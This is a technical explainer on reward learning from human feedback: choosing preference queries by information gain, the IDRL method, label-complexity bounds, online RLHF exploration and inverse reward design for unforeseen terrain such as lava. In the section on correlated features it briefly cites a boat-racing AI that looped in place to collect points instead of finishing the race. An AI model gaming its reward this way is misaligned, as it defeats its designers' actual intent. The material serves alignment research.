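| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the answer | 0 | 2 |
| After it, exact posterior | 0.92 | 1.15 |
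| After it, Laplace approximation | 0.77 | 1.06 |

The exact posterior has a longer tail toward large differences, so its mean lies above its peak. The Laplace approximation puts the mean at the peak, and here it also makes the variance slightly too small. The answer gives no information about the sum of the two rewards, so each reward stays quite uncertain, with its variance falling only from 1 to 0.77.

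The last step is prediction. For a new pair of shots, the robot computes two means and a 2 × 2 covariance matrix from the kernel values between the new shots and the old ones. Suppose shot C is 0.5 away from A and far from B, with θ = 1. Its mean is 0.78 times A's, or 0.30, and its variance is 0.86. The predicted answer to a comparison is

P(person prefers C to B) = Φ(m / √(v + 1)),

where m is the gap between the means and v is the variance of the difference, Var(C) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(C, B). Here m is 0.68 and v is 1.26, so the robot predicts a 67% chance that the person would choose C, a shot that nobody has seen.

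### How much a question is worth

A comparison can provide at most 1 bit of information, and most provide less. Ranking eight targets means identifying one of 40,320 possible orders, which takes 15.3 bits. Each method in the mini-golf study had only 15 questions, so most of them had to be informative.

The information gain of a question is the expected reduction in the entropy H of the reward function, where entropy measures uncertainty in bits:

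gain = H(f) − E[H(f | answer)].

This is hard to compute directly. A reward function has a value at infinitely many points, so its entropy is not well defined. The robot would also need to compute a new posterior for every possible answer to every possible question. With 1,000 stored trajectories, there are about 500,000 pairs to ask about and a million possible answers.

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, avoid the problem by turning the formula around. The gain is the mutual information between the reward function and the answer, H(f) + H(answer) − H(f, answer), which treats the two symmetrically. It is therefore also equal to

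gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | f)].

This is the epistemic part of the earlier split of total entropy. It equals the entropy of the predicted answer minus the average entropy that would remain if the reward function were known. An answer has only two possible values, so both terms lie between 0 and 1 bit. The robot can compute them for every pair from the single posterior it already has.

For a Gaussian process with a probit likelihood, Houlsby and colleagues also derived a formula that needs no sampling. With a noise variance of 1 on the reward difference, and m and v as before,

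gain ≈ h(Φ(m / √(v + 1))) − (C / √(v + C²)) × exp(−m² / (2(v + C²))),

where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer and C = √(π ln 2 / 2), about 1.04. The second term relies on a close match between h(Φ(x)) and a bell-shaped curve, which never differ by more than 0.003. Four questions show how the two terms interact.

| Question | m | v | Entropy of predicted answer | Expected entropy once reward is known | Gain in bits |
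| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two different shots, little known about either | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0.463 | 0.537 |
| Two very similar shots | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.957 | 0.043 |
| The same shot twice | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two different shots, one probably better | 3 | 4 | 0.436 | 0.191 | 0.245 |

In the first three rows the robot gives either answer a 50% chance, so the first term is at its maximum and only the second term differs. When the shots are very similar, their rewards are close under every plausible reward function, and the person would more or less have to guess. The kernel captures this automatically by giving similar shots a high covariance, and therefore a small v. When the shots differ and little is known about them, most plausible reward functions imply a clear preference in either direction, so the person can usually answer, but the robot can't predict what the answer will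 be.

For a question to be useful, the robot must also be unsure how the person will answer. The question in the last row is the easiest of the four for the person, but the robot already gives one answer a 91% chance, so it expects to learn less than half as much from this question as from the first.

Houlsby and colleagues tested the method without the second term, using only the entropy of the predicted answer. It performed poorly on an artificial dataset with a block of noisy points. On many real classification datasets it did as well as the full formula, probably because those datasets contained little noise. Comparisons of robot behaviour are more like the artificial dataset, because the noise depends on the question. If a robot shows two nearly identical shots, the question is almost unanswerable.

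They also used a cancer dataset to measure how much information is lost by approximating the posterior. Choosing a question with the Laplace approximation lost about 40% of the information that the best available question would have given. Expectation propagation, a slower method that fits the normal distribution to one answer at a time, lost about 7%, and the closed formula lost almost nothing. These figures come from one classification dataset and may not carry over to mini-golf, but they suggest that the robot could have learned more from the same number of questions. Bıyık and colleagues say they chose the Laplace approximation for its speed.

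### Why an older method could ask about the same shot twice

Volume removal was a popular way to choose comparisons before information gain. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for learning how people want a car to drive. After each answer, the system multiplies the weight of each candidate reward function by the probability of that answer under that candidate, without rescaling the weights to add up to 1. The volume removed is the total weight lost, and the system picks the question expected to remove the most.

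If the system gives one answer a probability of p, then that answer leaves a total weight of p, and the other leaves 1 − p. The expected loss is

1 − p² − (1 − p)²,

which is highest, at 0.5, when p is 50%. It depends on nothing except p. Volume removal therefore gives the first three questions in the table the same top score of 0.5, and the last one 0.16.

The flaw is clear when a question shows the same shot twice. Each answer has a probability of 50% under every candidate reward function, so either answer halves every weight. This removes half of the volume, but the system learns nothing because the weights keep the same proportions.

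Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved that comparing a trajectory with itself is always among the best possible questions under volume removal. They concluded that the method had worked in practice only because the search for the best question usually stopped at a local optimum. Even then, the questions could be very hard. In their example, a household robot must learn how fast to move when it reaches for a plate, and all speeds from 0 to 10 metres per second are equally likely. Volume removal splits the range in half, so the robot asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. Under information gain, comparing a trajectory with itself scores 0, the lowest possible value.

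They compared the two methods on 100 simulated users in each of four robot tasks, and the robot learned faster with information gain in all of them. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) reports the same advantage, and in both papers information gain reduced wrong answers most in the early questions. But the simulated users made only slightly fewer mistakes with information gain than with random questions. Much of the difference in difficulty between the two methods' questions therefore came from how hard the volume removal questions were.

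Fifteen people answered questions about two simulated robots, and twelve people answered questions about a physical Fetch robot. There were 15 questions from each method, in a random order. Participants found the information gain questions easier in every task, while volume removal produced several pairs that they couldn't tell apart.

*Asking Easy Questions* also gives a rule for when to stop asking. Each question has a cost, in the same units as the information, and the robot stops when no question is expected to yield more information than its cost. Looking further ahead would not help, because answers overlap in what they reveal, so later questions can't be expected to gain more per question than the best one available now. The cost is hard to set, because there is no obvious way to convert a minute of someone's time into bits.

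Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that the robot's ability to identify easy questions depends on how well its choice model predicts what people find easy. For example, if a person struggles to judge fast shots but the model assumes the same noise for all shots, the formula will score questions about fast shots too highly.

### The mini-golf study

The 2020 study compared three ways of learning from 15 questions. The first used a Gaussian process and chose questions by information gain. The second also used a Gaussian process but asked random questions. The third chose questions by information gain but assumed a linear reward, a weighted sum of speed and angle.

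Ten people aged 19 to 28 each answered 50 questions in a shuffled order: 15 for each method and 5 random ones that the researchers held out for testing. The robot then took the shot that each learned reward function rated highest, and the person scored it from 1 (very bad) to 9 (very good). The shots followed no fixed order, so people could not use the order to tell which method had produced each one.

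| Method | Accuracy on test questions | Rating of the final shot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian process, information gain | 0.74 | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 0.62 | 5.1 |
| Linear reward, information gain | 0.62 | 3.4 |

The differences between the first row and the others were statistically significant at the 5% level, but the study was small. Ten people answered 5 test questions each, so the gap in accuracy is between 37 and 31 correct predictions out of 50. The standard errors on the ratings were 0.6 or 0.7, so the gap between the first and last rows is the most reliable result.

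A linear reward cannot represent a person whose favourite target is in the middle. For three shots at the same speed and at angles of −20, 0 and 20 degrees, the reward of the middle shot is exactly halfway between the other two, whatever weight the model puts on the angle, so it can never be higher than both. Over the whole range of shots, a linear reward reaches its maximum at the edge, near a corner. It therefore did well only occasionally, when the favourite target was close to an edge.

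More questions would not have helped, because the model was misspecified: none of the reward functions it could represent matched the true one. As answers accumulate, the posterior over the two weights narrows around the least bad pair, so the variance falls even though the robot still cannot learn the best shot. The wrong model also leads to worse questions. Bıyık and colleagues show that the questions chosen using the linear model covered only shots near the boundary, some of which sent the ball outside the area with the targets.

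A designer could fix the linear model by adding features such as the distance to each target, but would have to tell the robot where the targets are. The Gaussian process needed only speed and angle, because its reward function can rise and fall anywhere in the plane.

The two weaker methods were equally accurate on the test questions, yet people rated their final shots 5.1 and 3.4. Test accuracy measures how well a model ranks random pairs of shots, but the quality of the final shot depends on whether the model is right about the shot it scores highest. The same mismatch leads to overoptimisation in language models, and it appeared here with only two features and 15 questions.

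In the study, the robot used uncertainty to choose its questions but not its final shot, which was the one with the highest estimated reward, however uncertain that estimate was. The results are therefore evidence that using uncertainty helps a robot ask good questions, but the study didn't test whether it also helps a robot act cautiously.

### Simulations and a harder test

The researchers also ran simulations, in which they knew the true reward and could ask up to 200 questions. One task, driving near another car, had four features, and another, hitting a falling capsule into a basket, had two. The Gaussian process did better than the linear model when the true reward was quadratic. When the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster, but the Gaussian process caught up.

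Choosing questions by information gain beat random choice in both tasks, but this result depended on how Bıyık and colleagues built the test set. Most random trajectories are dull, with the car rocking back and forth or the robot missing the capsule, so the researchers tested on trajectories spread evenly over the range of possible behaviour. They warn that on a test set full of dull trajectories, random questions can look as good as chosen ones or better, because random questions are mostly about dull trajectories too. Information gain helps when unusual behaviour matters, as it usually does when the concern is safety.

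Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*, added a simulated swimming robot with ten features. They made these features by averaging the robot's angles, speeds and motor forces over time, rather than designing them by hand. When the true reward was linear, the Gaussian process was still behind the linear model after 200 questions.

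### Where the method stops working

The swimming robot illustrates the main limit of a Gaussian process with this kind of kernel. The model learns about a shot from nearby shots, and in many dimensions most points have no close neighbours. If a feature's range is ten times the distance over which one answer is informative, covering one feature takes about 10 answers, two takes 100, and ten takes 10 billion. A linear model avoids this because every answer changes its prediction everywhere, which works well if the true reward is linear.

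Computation also limits the method. The time needed to fit the process grows with the cube of the number of trajectories in the data, so twice as many comparisons can take eight times as long. That is no problem for 15 comparisons, but it rules out the plain method for the hundreds of thousands that developers use for language models. Choosing each question can also keep a person waiting a long time. In the 2023 paper, searching all pairs of 1,000 trajectories took about 83 seconds per question.

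Someone also has to choose the features. Speed and angle are enough for mini-golf because they determine where the ball goes. But suppose a person disliked shots in which the robot's arm passed close to their face. Two shots with the same speed and angle but different arm movements would have identical features. The robot would give them equal rewards with a variance of 0 for the difference, and so would calculate that asking about them was worthless. A Gaussian process's uncertainty covers regions of feature space that lack data, but not what the features leave out. Later methods learn the features with a neural network, which makes the uncertainty much harder to compute.

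The model also assumes that a single reward function underlies all of a person's answers. *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes* challenges this assumption in Chu and Ghahramani's method and extends the method to people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Benavoli and Azzimonti extend the approach to people who weigh several conflicting goals or can't detect small differences. These versions make weaker assumptions about how people choose, but someone still has to decide which features the model receives.

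Information gain counts all knowledge about the reward function equally. A robot that needs to play one good shot gains little from learning which of two bad shots is worse, but the formula may well select that question. In the 2023 paper, Bıyık and colleagues tried requiring one option in every pair to be the robot's current best guess. This cut the time to choose a question to 0.12 seconds. It also found good trajectories sooner in the driving and swimming tasks, although the original method eventually found better ones in driving.

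## Asking only the questions that affect the choice of policy

The mini-golf robot chose questions to learn as much as possible about the whole reward function. But many reward functions share the same best policy, so an answer can rule out half of them without changing what the robot should do. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method, IDRL, that chooses questions by how much their answers would reveal about the difference between policies.

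In their opening example, a robot collects food for a person and can ask the person to rate each item. The map contains a cherry, an apple, some corn and a pear. The robot has only four steps and cannot pass through walls, so just two policies could be best. One collects the cherry and the apple, and the other collects the cherry and the corn. To learn an accurate reward function, the robot would have to ask about all four foods, but to choose between these policies it needs to ask only about the apple and the corn.

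### Why shared states drop out

A policy's return is the total reward it collects, and its expected return weights each state's reward by the expected number of visits. For two policies that expect to visit state s n₁(s) and n₂(s) times, the difference in expected return is

G₁ − G₂ = Σ (n₁(s) − n₂(s)) × r(s).

If both policies visit a state equally often, its reward cancels. In the food example, only r(apple) − r(corn) is left.

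Suppose the robot's beliefs about the four rewards are independent and normal, each with variance 1, and every answer has noise with variance 0.25. The difference in return then has variance 2. The table shows the effect of five questions. In the last two, the person says how much better one food is than the other.

| Question | Bits about the reward function | Variance of the difference afterwards | Bits about the difference |
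| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rate the cherry | 1.16 | 2 | 0 |
| Rate the pear | 1.16 | 2 | 0 |
| Rate the apple | 1.16 | 1.2 | 0.37 |
| Compare the cherry with the pear | 1.58 | 2 | 0 |
| Compare the apple with the corn | 1.58 | 0.22 | 1.58 |

Plain information gain scores the two comparisons equally, although one of them cannot affect the choice of policy. Rating the cherry makes the robot more certain of each policy's return, reducing the variance from 2 to 1.2, but the answer shifts the robot's estimates of both returns by the same amount.

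Asking about a shared state is useless only if its reward gives no information about the rewards of the other states. If the kernel gave the cherry and the apple a covariance of 0.5, perhaps because both are fruit, a rating of the cherry would lower the variance of the difference to 1.8. The rating would provide 0.08 bits, still far less than asking about the apple.

### How the algorithm chooses a question

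Most tasks have too many policies to list, so IDRL works with a small set of candidates. It repeats four steps:

1. Draw several reward functions from the posterior and find the best policy for each. A policy enters the set about as often as the posterior says it is best.
2. Find the two candidates whose difference in return is most uncertain.
3. Ask the question with the highest information gain about that difference.
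4. Update the posterior with the answer.

With a Gaussian process, the second step selects the pair whose difference has the largest variance, and the third selects the question that would leave the smallest variance. The robot can compute both variances exactly before it asks, because the remaining variance depends on the question but not on the answer. This requires answers that are sums or differences of rewards plus normal noise, as ratings are. When a person says only which of two options is better, Lindner and colleagues approximate the answer as a noisy measurement of the difference in reward.

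Lindner and colleagues reject asking whatever reveals most about which policy is best, for two reasons. It requires a probability for every possible policy, which is intractable. It also treats all mistakes alike, so a robot could use its questions to find out which of two policies is better when their returns are 10 and 10.01.

The second step accounts for how uncertain the difference between two policies is but not for its expected size, so the robot may study a pair in which one policy is very probably better. The only protection against this is that a policy with little chance of being best rarely enters the candidate set.

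After the last question, the robot trains a policy on the posterior mean. As in mini-golf, it uses uncertainty to choose its questions but not its final behaviour.

### What the experiments found

Lindner and colleagues simulated every answer using a true reward function hidden from the learner. They measured regret, which is the return of the best policy minus the return of the learned one. They compared IDRL with random questions, information gain about the reward and, where applicable, three other methods. Expected improvement searches for rewards higher than the best one found so far. Expected policy divergence picks the question whose answer should change the current policy most. Maximum regret compares policies that do well under one plausible reward function and badly under another.

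*Algorithmic Foundations for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lindner, 2023) describes two toy environments that isolate the reasons why the method should help. One is a chain of 20 states in which the agent cannot control its movement through the first half, so rewards there cannot affect its choices. In the other, the path forks, and the agent moves at random along whichever branch it takes. Every state on the lower branch has a reward of 0.8. The upper branch contains a state with a higher reward, but the branch's average reward is lower, so a method that looks for the single highest reward would concentrate on the wrong branch.

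In both environments, and in 10 × 10 grids with randomly placed walls and objects, IDRL found better policies with fewer questions, although its reward estimate was usually less accurate on average across all states. This is direct evidence that a more accurate reward function doesn't always give a better policy.

IDRL's advantage varied a great deal. In the simulated driving task from earlier work, it did only slightly better than plain information gain. Its advantage was largest in a corridor task, where a simulated swimming robot or four-legged "ant" had to move forward and stop at a goal. The simulated expert rated short clips of behaviour, and the table gives the regret after 20 ratings.

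| Method | Swimmer | Ant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random questions | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Expected improvement | 12.0 | 17.5 |
| IDRL, new candidates after every question | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, candidates drawn once | 7.6 | 12 |

The other methods' questions covered the whole corridor. IDRL's first questions were about clips near the start, where its early policies stayed, and later ones were about clips farther along, as the policies learned to travel. Plain information gain did no better than random questions here. IDRL took about 40 hours when it updated the candidate policies after every question, while the other methods took two to three hours.

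The neural-network version learns from comparisons of clips. It trains a network with the Bradley–Terry model, then applies a Laplace approximation to the last layer only, so the posterior is again Gaussian. Finding new best policies from scratch would take too long, so the system keeps three candidate policies and retrains them periodically. Lindner and colleagues tested it on eight standard simulated control tasks with 1,400 comparisons each. On average, it learned good policies faster than methods that chose questions at random or by plain information gain. It was clearly better in a hopping task, about equal in a walking task and worse than random in a running task called HalfCheetah. It took about 80 hours on a graphics processor instead of 20.

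Part of the average gain may have come from a wider choice of questions, because the candidate policies also produced clips to ask about. A variant without those clips usually did worse, though not in every task. All of these experiments used simulated answers, so they show that fewer simulated answers were needed, but not whether people would find the questions easy to answer.

### How many labels a problem needs

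Lindner shows that, with finitely many states, fixed candidate policies and answers of the kind described above, this is a transductive linear bandit problem. The learner wants the best item in one set but can test only the items in another. IDRL resembles an algorithm with proven guarantees for that problem, but this does not establish a guarantee for IDRL.

Guarantees for learning from comparisons have mostly covered the worst case. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) proves a bound on the number of labels that adapts to how hard a particular problem is. The learner has a fixed pool of answer pairs and must predict the preferred answer in every pair. Each label is one person's choice between the two answers in a pair.

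Zhao and Jun observe that the width of a confidence interval can be a poor guide to which question to ask. If the interval for the reward gap between two answers runs from 1 to 5, the learner is very unsure of the gap's size but already knows which answer is better. If the interval for another pair runs from −0.3 to 0.5, it is much narrower, but the learner still doesn't know which answer is better. Methods that reduce the widest interval would ask about the first pair, while Zhao and Jun's method would ask about the second.

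The difficulty of a problem is then

ρ* = min over allocations of (max over pairs of V / gap²).

An allocation is a way of dividing the labels among the pairs, and V is the variance of the estimated gap under that allocation, multiplied by the number of labels. The number of labels the algorithm needs grows in proportion to ρ*, apart from logarithms and some terms that do not grow as the gaps shrink. The paper also proves a lower bound for any equally reliable method. If no gap exceeds 5, the main term in the algorithm's label count is within a factor of about 19 of that bound, again ignoring logarithms and fixed constants. If gaps can reach 10, the factor is about 2,750, so the claim of near-optimality is strong only when no comparison is very one-sided.

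The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that people answer according to a known choice model such as Bradley–Terry, and that no pair is exactly tied. The algorithm also needs, in advance, a bound on how one-sided the answers can be. At the end it repeats all its chosen questions, because the confidence bound does not hold for data collected when earlier answers influenced the choice of questions.

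Zhao and Jun therefore offer a simpler greedy rule, which asks about the pair with the largest value of

width of the confidence interval on either side − size of the estimated gap.

Suppose there are d unrelated pairs, one with a small gap of ε and the rest with a gap of 1. A method that chooses queries only by width spreads its labels almost evenly and needs on the order of d/ε² labels. The greedy rule stops querying a pair once the preference is clear, so it needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels versus 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

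Asking only about apparent near-ties can work badly. In a synthetic test with 60 easy pairs and 40 hard ones, the hard pairs depended on nearly the same combination of features. A method that always chose the pair with the smallest estimated gap kept asking about the hard pairs, learned little about the other features, and performed far worse than the other methods. A practical version of the full algorithm outperformed all five alternatives in this test.

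Zhao and Jun disagree with Lindner and colleagues about what a reward model is for. They object to judging it only by whether it finds the best answer, because it could do that and still confuse the second-best answer with the third. That confusion is harmless for a robot that will carry out one policy, but it matters for a language model trained with a KL penalty, where every answer's probability depends on its reward. However, ranking every pair correctly means using many labels on near-ties. In the example above, about half of the 200 labels go to a single pair in which a wrong choice would lower the reward by only 0.1. Zhao and Jun leave open how the accuracy of the reward model affects the final language model.

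### When a system compares the wrong answers

In online RLHF, developers alternate between collecting people's comparisons of the policy's own answers and updating the policy. Some published methods are optimistic, meaning that they favour answers that might be very good. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, proved that some of these methods can lead developers to collect useless comparisons for an extremely long time.

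Their example has three possible answers. Answer A has a reward of 1, while B and C have a reward of 0. One published method, VPO, measures rewards relative to a fixed baseline, which here mostly gives answer A. Suppose A doesn't appear in the first comparison. The system has no data on how B and C compare with A, so optimism makes both look promising, and the next policy almost always gives one of them. People then compare B with C, which doesn't show how either compares with A. As in the food example, their judgments are informative about a difference that doesn't matter.

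The probability of giving answer A falls to at most exp(−R/τ), where R is the highest reward the system considers possible and τ is the strength of the KL penalty. With probability at least 16%, the policy stays at least 0.5 below the best achievable score for exp(R/τ)/2 rounds, which is about 11,000 rounds if R/τ is 10 and 240 million if it is 20.

Comparing each new answer with one from a fixed reference policy can fail too. If the reference nearly always gives a terrible answer, every reasonable answer beats it, and the system never learns which reasonable answer is better. Li and Yan instead compare an answer from the current policy with one from the previous round's policy, so the standard of comparison rises as the policy improves. They proved that the total regret over T rounds then grows no faster than

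T^((τ+1)/(τ+2)),

multiplied by a factor that is polynomial, and not exponential, in the number of answers and the reward range. For a τ of 0.01 or 0.02, which they cite as typical in practice, the exponent is about 0.5. The average regret per round then falls by a factor of ten for every hundredfold increase in rounds. With a τ of 1 it would take a thousandfold increase.

The result assumes comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model, a finite list of possible answers and no prompts, so the system in effect answers the same question repeatedly. The simplified bound also assumes that the reference policy does not heavily favour answers that people strongly dislike. The bound gives no usable estimate of how many labels a language model needs, because it grows with the number of possible answers, which is enormous for a language model. The examples of failure apply more readily to language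 models, because they need only three answers.

### When the environment changes

One reason to learn a reward function instead of a policy is that the reward function should still apply when the environment changes. IDRL gives up part of that advantage. If someone removes a wall that kept the robot from reaching the pear, the robot won't know whether the person likes pears. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not be the best way to learn a reward that generalises, and suggest choosing questions for a range of environments instead of one.

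The gap in knowledge need not be dangerous if the robot keeps its full posterior. The pear's reward still has a variance of 1, so the robot can detect that it should ask again. If the developers keep only the mean, the pear's estimated reward is 0, with nothing to show that it is less certain than the others.

Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the designer specify what the reward function will have to get right, including in an environment other than the one where people answer questions. They treat two reward functions as equivalent if they lead to the same behaviour in the respect that matters, such as the same ranking of trajectories. The designer supplies an alignment measure a(r, r′), which is high when r and r′ behave alike. The system then asks the question with the highest value of

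Σ P(answer) × E[a(r, r′) | answer],

where the sum runs over the possible answers, and r and r′ are two independent draws from the posterior after that answer. Nobody knows the true reward, so one draw stands in for it. Once all the plausible reward functions are equivalent, further questions have no value, even if the posterior is still wide.

In the food example, suppose the robot doesn't know whether the person prefers apples to corn or whether they prefer cherries to pears, and all four combinations are equally likely. Let a be 0 if two reward functions have the same best policy and −1 otherwise. Either question, answered without error, gives 1 bit of information about the reward function. After the question about cherries and pears, two reward functions drawn from the robot's updated beliefs still have different best policies half the time, so the average of a is −0.5. After the question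 about apples and corn, they always have the same best policy, so the average is 0. If the pear will be within reach later, the designer can change a so that the question about cherries and pears also counts.

Ellis and colleagues use Bayes' rule to rearrange the formula so that it needs only one set of samples from the current posterior, instead of a new posterior for every possible answer to every question. Unlike IDRL and maximum regret, their method doesn't have to find the best policy for each sampled reward function. Plain information gain is the special case in which the measure rewards certainty about every parameter.

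The paper tests three measures of how similar two reward functions are. The first checks whether they predict the same answers to a set of comparisons. The second compares the probabilities they imply over a set of trajectories. The third, EPIC distance, compares them while ignoring differences that don't affect the best policy. For the first two, the designer can take the comparisons or trajectories from the environment where the system will work.

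All three experiments involved such a move, with simulated people whose answers matched the true reward about 95% of the time:

- In a synthetic task with 15 features, 10 of the features had a different distribution in the new environment.
- A simulated robot arm learned where to hold a spoon when feeding a patient, and the designers then needed the reward for a different model of arm.
- A system learned to judge writing from comments on a Reddit forum for veterinary questions, and the researchers tested it on a philosophy forum.

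The new criterion beat plain information gain in each task, by up to 85%. In the synthetic task, choosing questions by a given measure gave the best score on that measure. In the Reddit task, the measure based on predicted answers won under both scores. Ellis and colleagues suggest this may be because the method plans only one question ahead. The preferences in that task came from randomly generated weights on features such as readability and sentiment, not from Reddit users. The researchers scored the learned reward functions rather than the policies those functions would produce, and they did not compare their method with IDRL.

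These results answer the objection only for changes that a designer can foresee. The feeding experiment worked because the researchers knew which arm would replace the first and could simulate its movements. If nobody expects the wall to come down, no alignment measure will include the pear, and a robot that had asked about all four foods would be better prepared.

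## Inverse reward design and the robot that meets lava

Designers who write a reward function by hand can also fail to foresee what a robot will meet. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants a mobile robot to reach a target quickly and avoid grass where it can. She tests her reward function on ground that contains only dirt, grass and targets, and the robot behaves well. Later the robot meets lava, which Alice never considered. Her reward function doesn't penalise lava, so a robot that takes the function literally drives into it.

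The researchers propose treating the written reward as evidence about the true reward, interpreted in light of the environment Alice wrote it for. They call this inference problem inverse reward design (IRD). Hadfield-Menell gave the example of a company that makes tidying robots on the podcast AXRP (2021). The company might fill a warehouse with mock living rooms and have engineers adjust the reward until the robots behave well in all of them. The finished reward is good evidence about how to behave in those rooms, but weak evidence about anything the rooms did not contain.

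Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that others are not, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. IRD likewise compares what Alice wrote with what she could have written instead.

### How a written reward becomes evidence

IRD assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of grass cells the robot crosses. Let u be the weights Alice wrote and w a candidate for the true weights. Let φ(u) be the average feature totals that the robot collects in the training environment when it plans with u. The probability that Alice writes u is then

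P(u | w) ∝ exp(β × w·φ(u)).

If w is correct, w·φ(u) is the true reward of the behaviour that u produces in training. Alice is therefore more likely to write a reward function that leads to good behaviour there. As with comparisons, β is large for a designer who rarely makes mistakes. Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

P(w | u) ∝ exp(β × w·φ(u)) / Z(w) × P(w),

where Z(w) adds up exp(β × w·φ(u′)) over every u′ that Alice could have written.

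Suppose β is 1 and the training map has two routes to the target: a dirt path of 10 cells and a shortcut of 6 cells, 4 of them grass. Under the true reward, the robot loses 1 for each cell it crosses and an extra g for each grass cell. Half of the reward functions Alice could write would send the robot along the path, and half would send it along the shortcut. She writes one that sends it along the path.

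| Extra cost of grass, g | True reward of path | True reward of shortcut | Chance that Alice's reward leads to the path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | −10 | −8 | 12% |
| 1 | −10 | −10 | 50% |
| 2 | −10 | −14 | 98% |
| 3 | −10 | −18 | 99.97% |

Alice's reward function is strong evidence that g is 2 rather than 0.5, since it multiplies the odds by about eight. It hardly distinguishes 2 from 3, because the path is clearly better in both cases. The penalty she wrote for grass affects the posterior only through the route it produces, so a penalty ten times as large would give the same posterior.

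The path crosses no grass, so exp(β × w·φ(u)) is the same in every row. The robot therefore learns about grass only from Z(w), which reflects how good the other routes would have been. Z(w) also prevents the robot from favouring a candidate merely because it gives every route a high reward.

Z(w) is very hard to compute. It covers every reward function that Alice could have written, which is an infinite number if the weights can take any value, and the robot has to solve a planning problem to find each φ(u′). Common sampling methods avoid computing a posterior's overall constant because it is the same for every candidate and cancels out, but they can't avoid Z(w) this way because it differs between candidates. Statisticians call such a likelihood doubly intractable.

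Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One adds up the terms for a random sample of the reward functions Alice could have written. The other replaces the sum over reward functions with a sum over all trajectories in the training environment, which turns IRD into a standard way of inferring a reward from an expert's behaviour. In this second approximation, the robot works out what it would do in training under the written reward, then treats that behaviour as if an expert had demonstrated it β times.

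### Why the weight on lava stays open

The training map contains no lava, so the lava total in φ(u) is 0 whatever reward function Alice writes. A candidate's lava weight is therefore multiplied by 0 in the numerator and in every term of Z(w). This makes Alice's reward function equally probable whether the true weight on lava is −100, 0 or 100. If the prior treats the lava weight as independent of the other weights, the posterior distribution of the lava weight is the same as its prior distribution.

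This is true even if Alice's code explicitly gives lava a weight of 0. Taken literally, that weight means lava is harmless. Under IRD, the 0 carries no information, because no other value would have changed what Alice saw in her tests.

The same reasoning applies to features that always occur together in training. Suppose the robot has two sensors that both correctly identify targets on the training map. Only the sum of the two target weights affects its behaviour there, so Alice may have meant the robot to rely on either sensor or on both. When the sensors later disagree, the posterior contains reward functions that favour each one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a boat-racing game in which an AI system looped in place to collect points instead of finishing the race. Points can be correlated with winning while a designer is choosing the reward, but stop being correlated with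 it later.

### Planning for the worst case

A robot that plans with the posterior mean may still cross the lava, because the mean does not reflect how uncertain the lava weight is. As Hadfield-Menell explained on AXRP, such a robot values unfamiliar ground at its prior average. As far as the robot can tell, the red cells could just as well help it reach the gold as harm it.

He and his colleagues instead had the robot draw a set of weights w₁, w₂, … from the posterior and plan for the worst of them. It can take the worst case once for the whole trajectory, choosing the trajectory with the highest value of

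min over i of wᵢ·φ(trajectory),

or separately at every step, choosing the one with the highest value of

Σ over steps of (min over i of wᵢ·φ(state)).

Suppose a route crosses one cell of lava and one of ice, both unfamiliar. Lava is worth −5 and ice 3 under one sample, and these values are swapped under the other. The route is worth −2 under either sample, so its worst case is −2. If the worst case is computed separately for each cell, it is −5 per cell and −10 for the route.

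The step-by-step version is more pessimistic because it combines bad outcomes that no single sampled reward function predicts together, but it was substantially more robust in a preliminary comparison. The researchers suspect this was because the robot had only a rough approximation of the posterior. To expose every danger on a route, the whole-trajectory version needs a single sample that gives low reward to all the unfamiliar terrain, while the step-by-step version can use a different sample for each kind of terrain.

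### A worst case needs a reference point

Hadfield-Menell recalled that his first attempt at risk-averse planning "totally failed", and that he took a long time to find out why. A written reward, like comparisons, doesn't show where zero lies, so each sampled reward function had an arbitrary constant added to it, and these constants often determined which sample was the worst.

Changing how the designer encodes the features has the same effect. In the next table, a robot chooses between options A and B using two sampled reward functions. The last two rows describe the same options after the designer shifts all the features so that B's are zero.

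| Option | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Average | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| A after the shift | 3 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| B after the shift | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Shifting the rewards so that B is worth 0 under every sample doesn't change the difference between A and B. A is still better by 3 under sample 1 and worse by 1 under sample 2. A robot that maximises the average therefore picks A before and after the shift. But a robot that plans for the worst case switches from A to B, because it now picks A only if A is better than B under every sample.

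The remedy is to choose something that has the same value under every sampled reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three choices, each of which leads to a different fallback when the robot is very uncertain:

- If the starting position is worth 0 under every sample, the robot tends to stay where it is.
- If the average features from training are worth 0, the robot tries to reproduce what it would have done in training.
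- If the robot subtracts a measure of the total reward available on the map, it looks for a route that compares well with the alternatives under every sample.

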